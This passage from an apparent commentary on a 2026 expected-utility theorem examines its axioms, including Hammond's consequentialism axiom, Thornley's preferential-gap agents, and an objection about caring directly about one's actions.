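The rest of the proof uses a separating hyperplane to get a utility for each outcome. The complete class theorem also uses one, but it starts with utilities and gets a probability for each state. Because the 2026 theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, it doesn't show that an agent should have probabilistic beliefs. The post includes the caveat that real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves.

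Its axioms are also close to the premises of Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. Choosing a successor commits a leader to a later choice, so a leader who picks someone unlike themselves is inconsistent in much the same way as someone who chooses differently when they have to commit in advance.

An agent with a preferential gap can reject the consequentialism axiom. Under Thornley's policy, the agent decides whether to trade the album for the egg based on whether it has already turned down the egg plus a dollar. Two such agents could face the same lotteries and rightly choose differently because their histories differ. The theorem excludes these agents by definition, so it doesn't show that they would do badly.

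A reader objected to the same axiom for another reason. Someone may want to climb a mountain for its own sake, not for any result. If the climb counts as part of the outcome, the person satisfies the axiom. But then the theorem requires some impossible lotteries, such as one where climbing the mountain is certain to lead to not having climbed it. The author replied that treating the climb as a goal, rather than as a single action, avoids this in many cases, but conceded that the theorem fails for anyone who cares directly about their actions.
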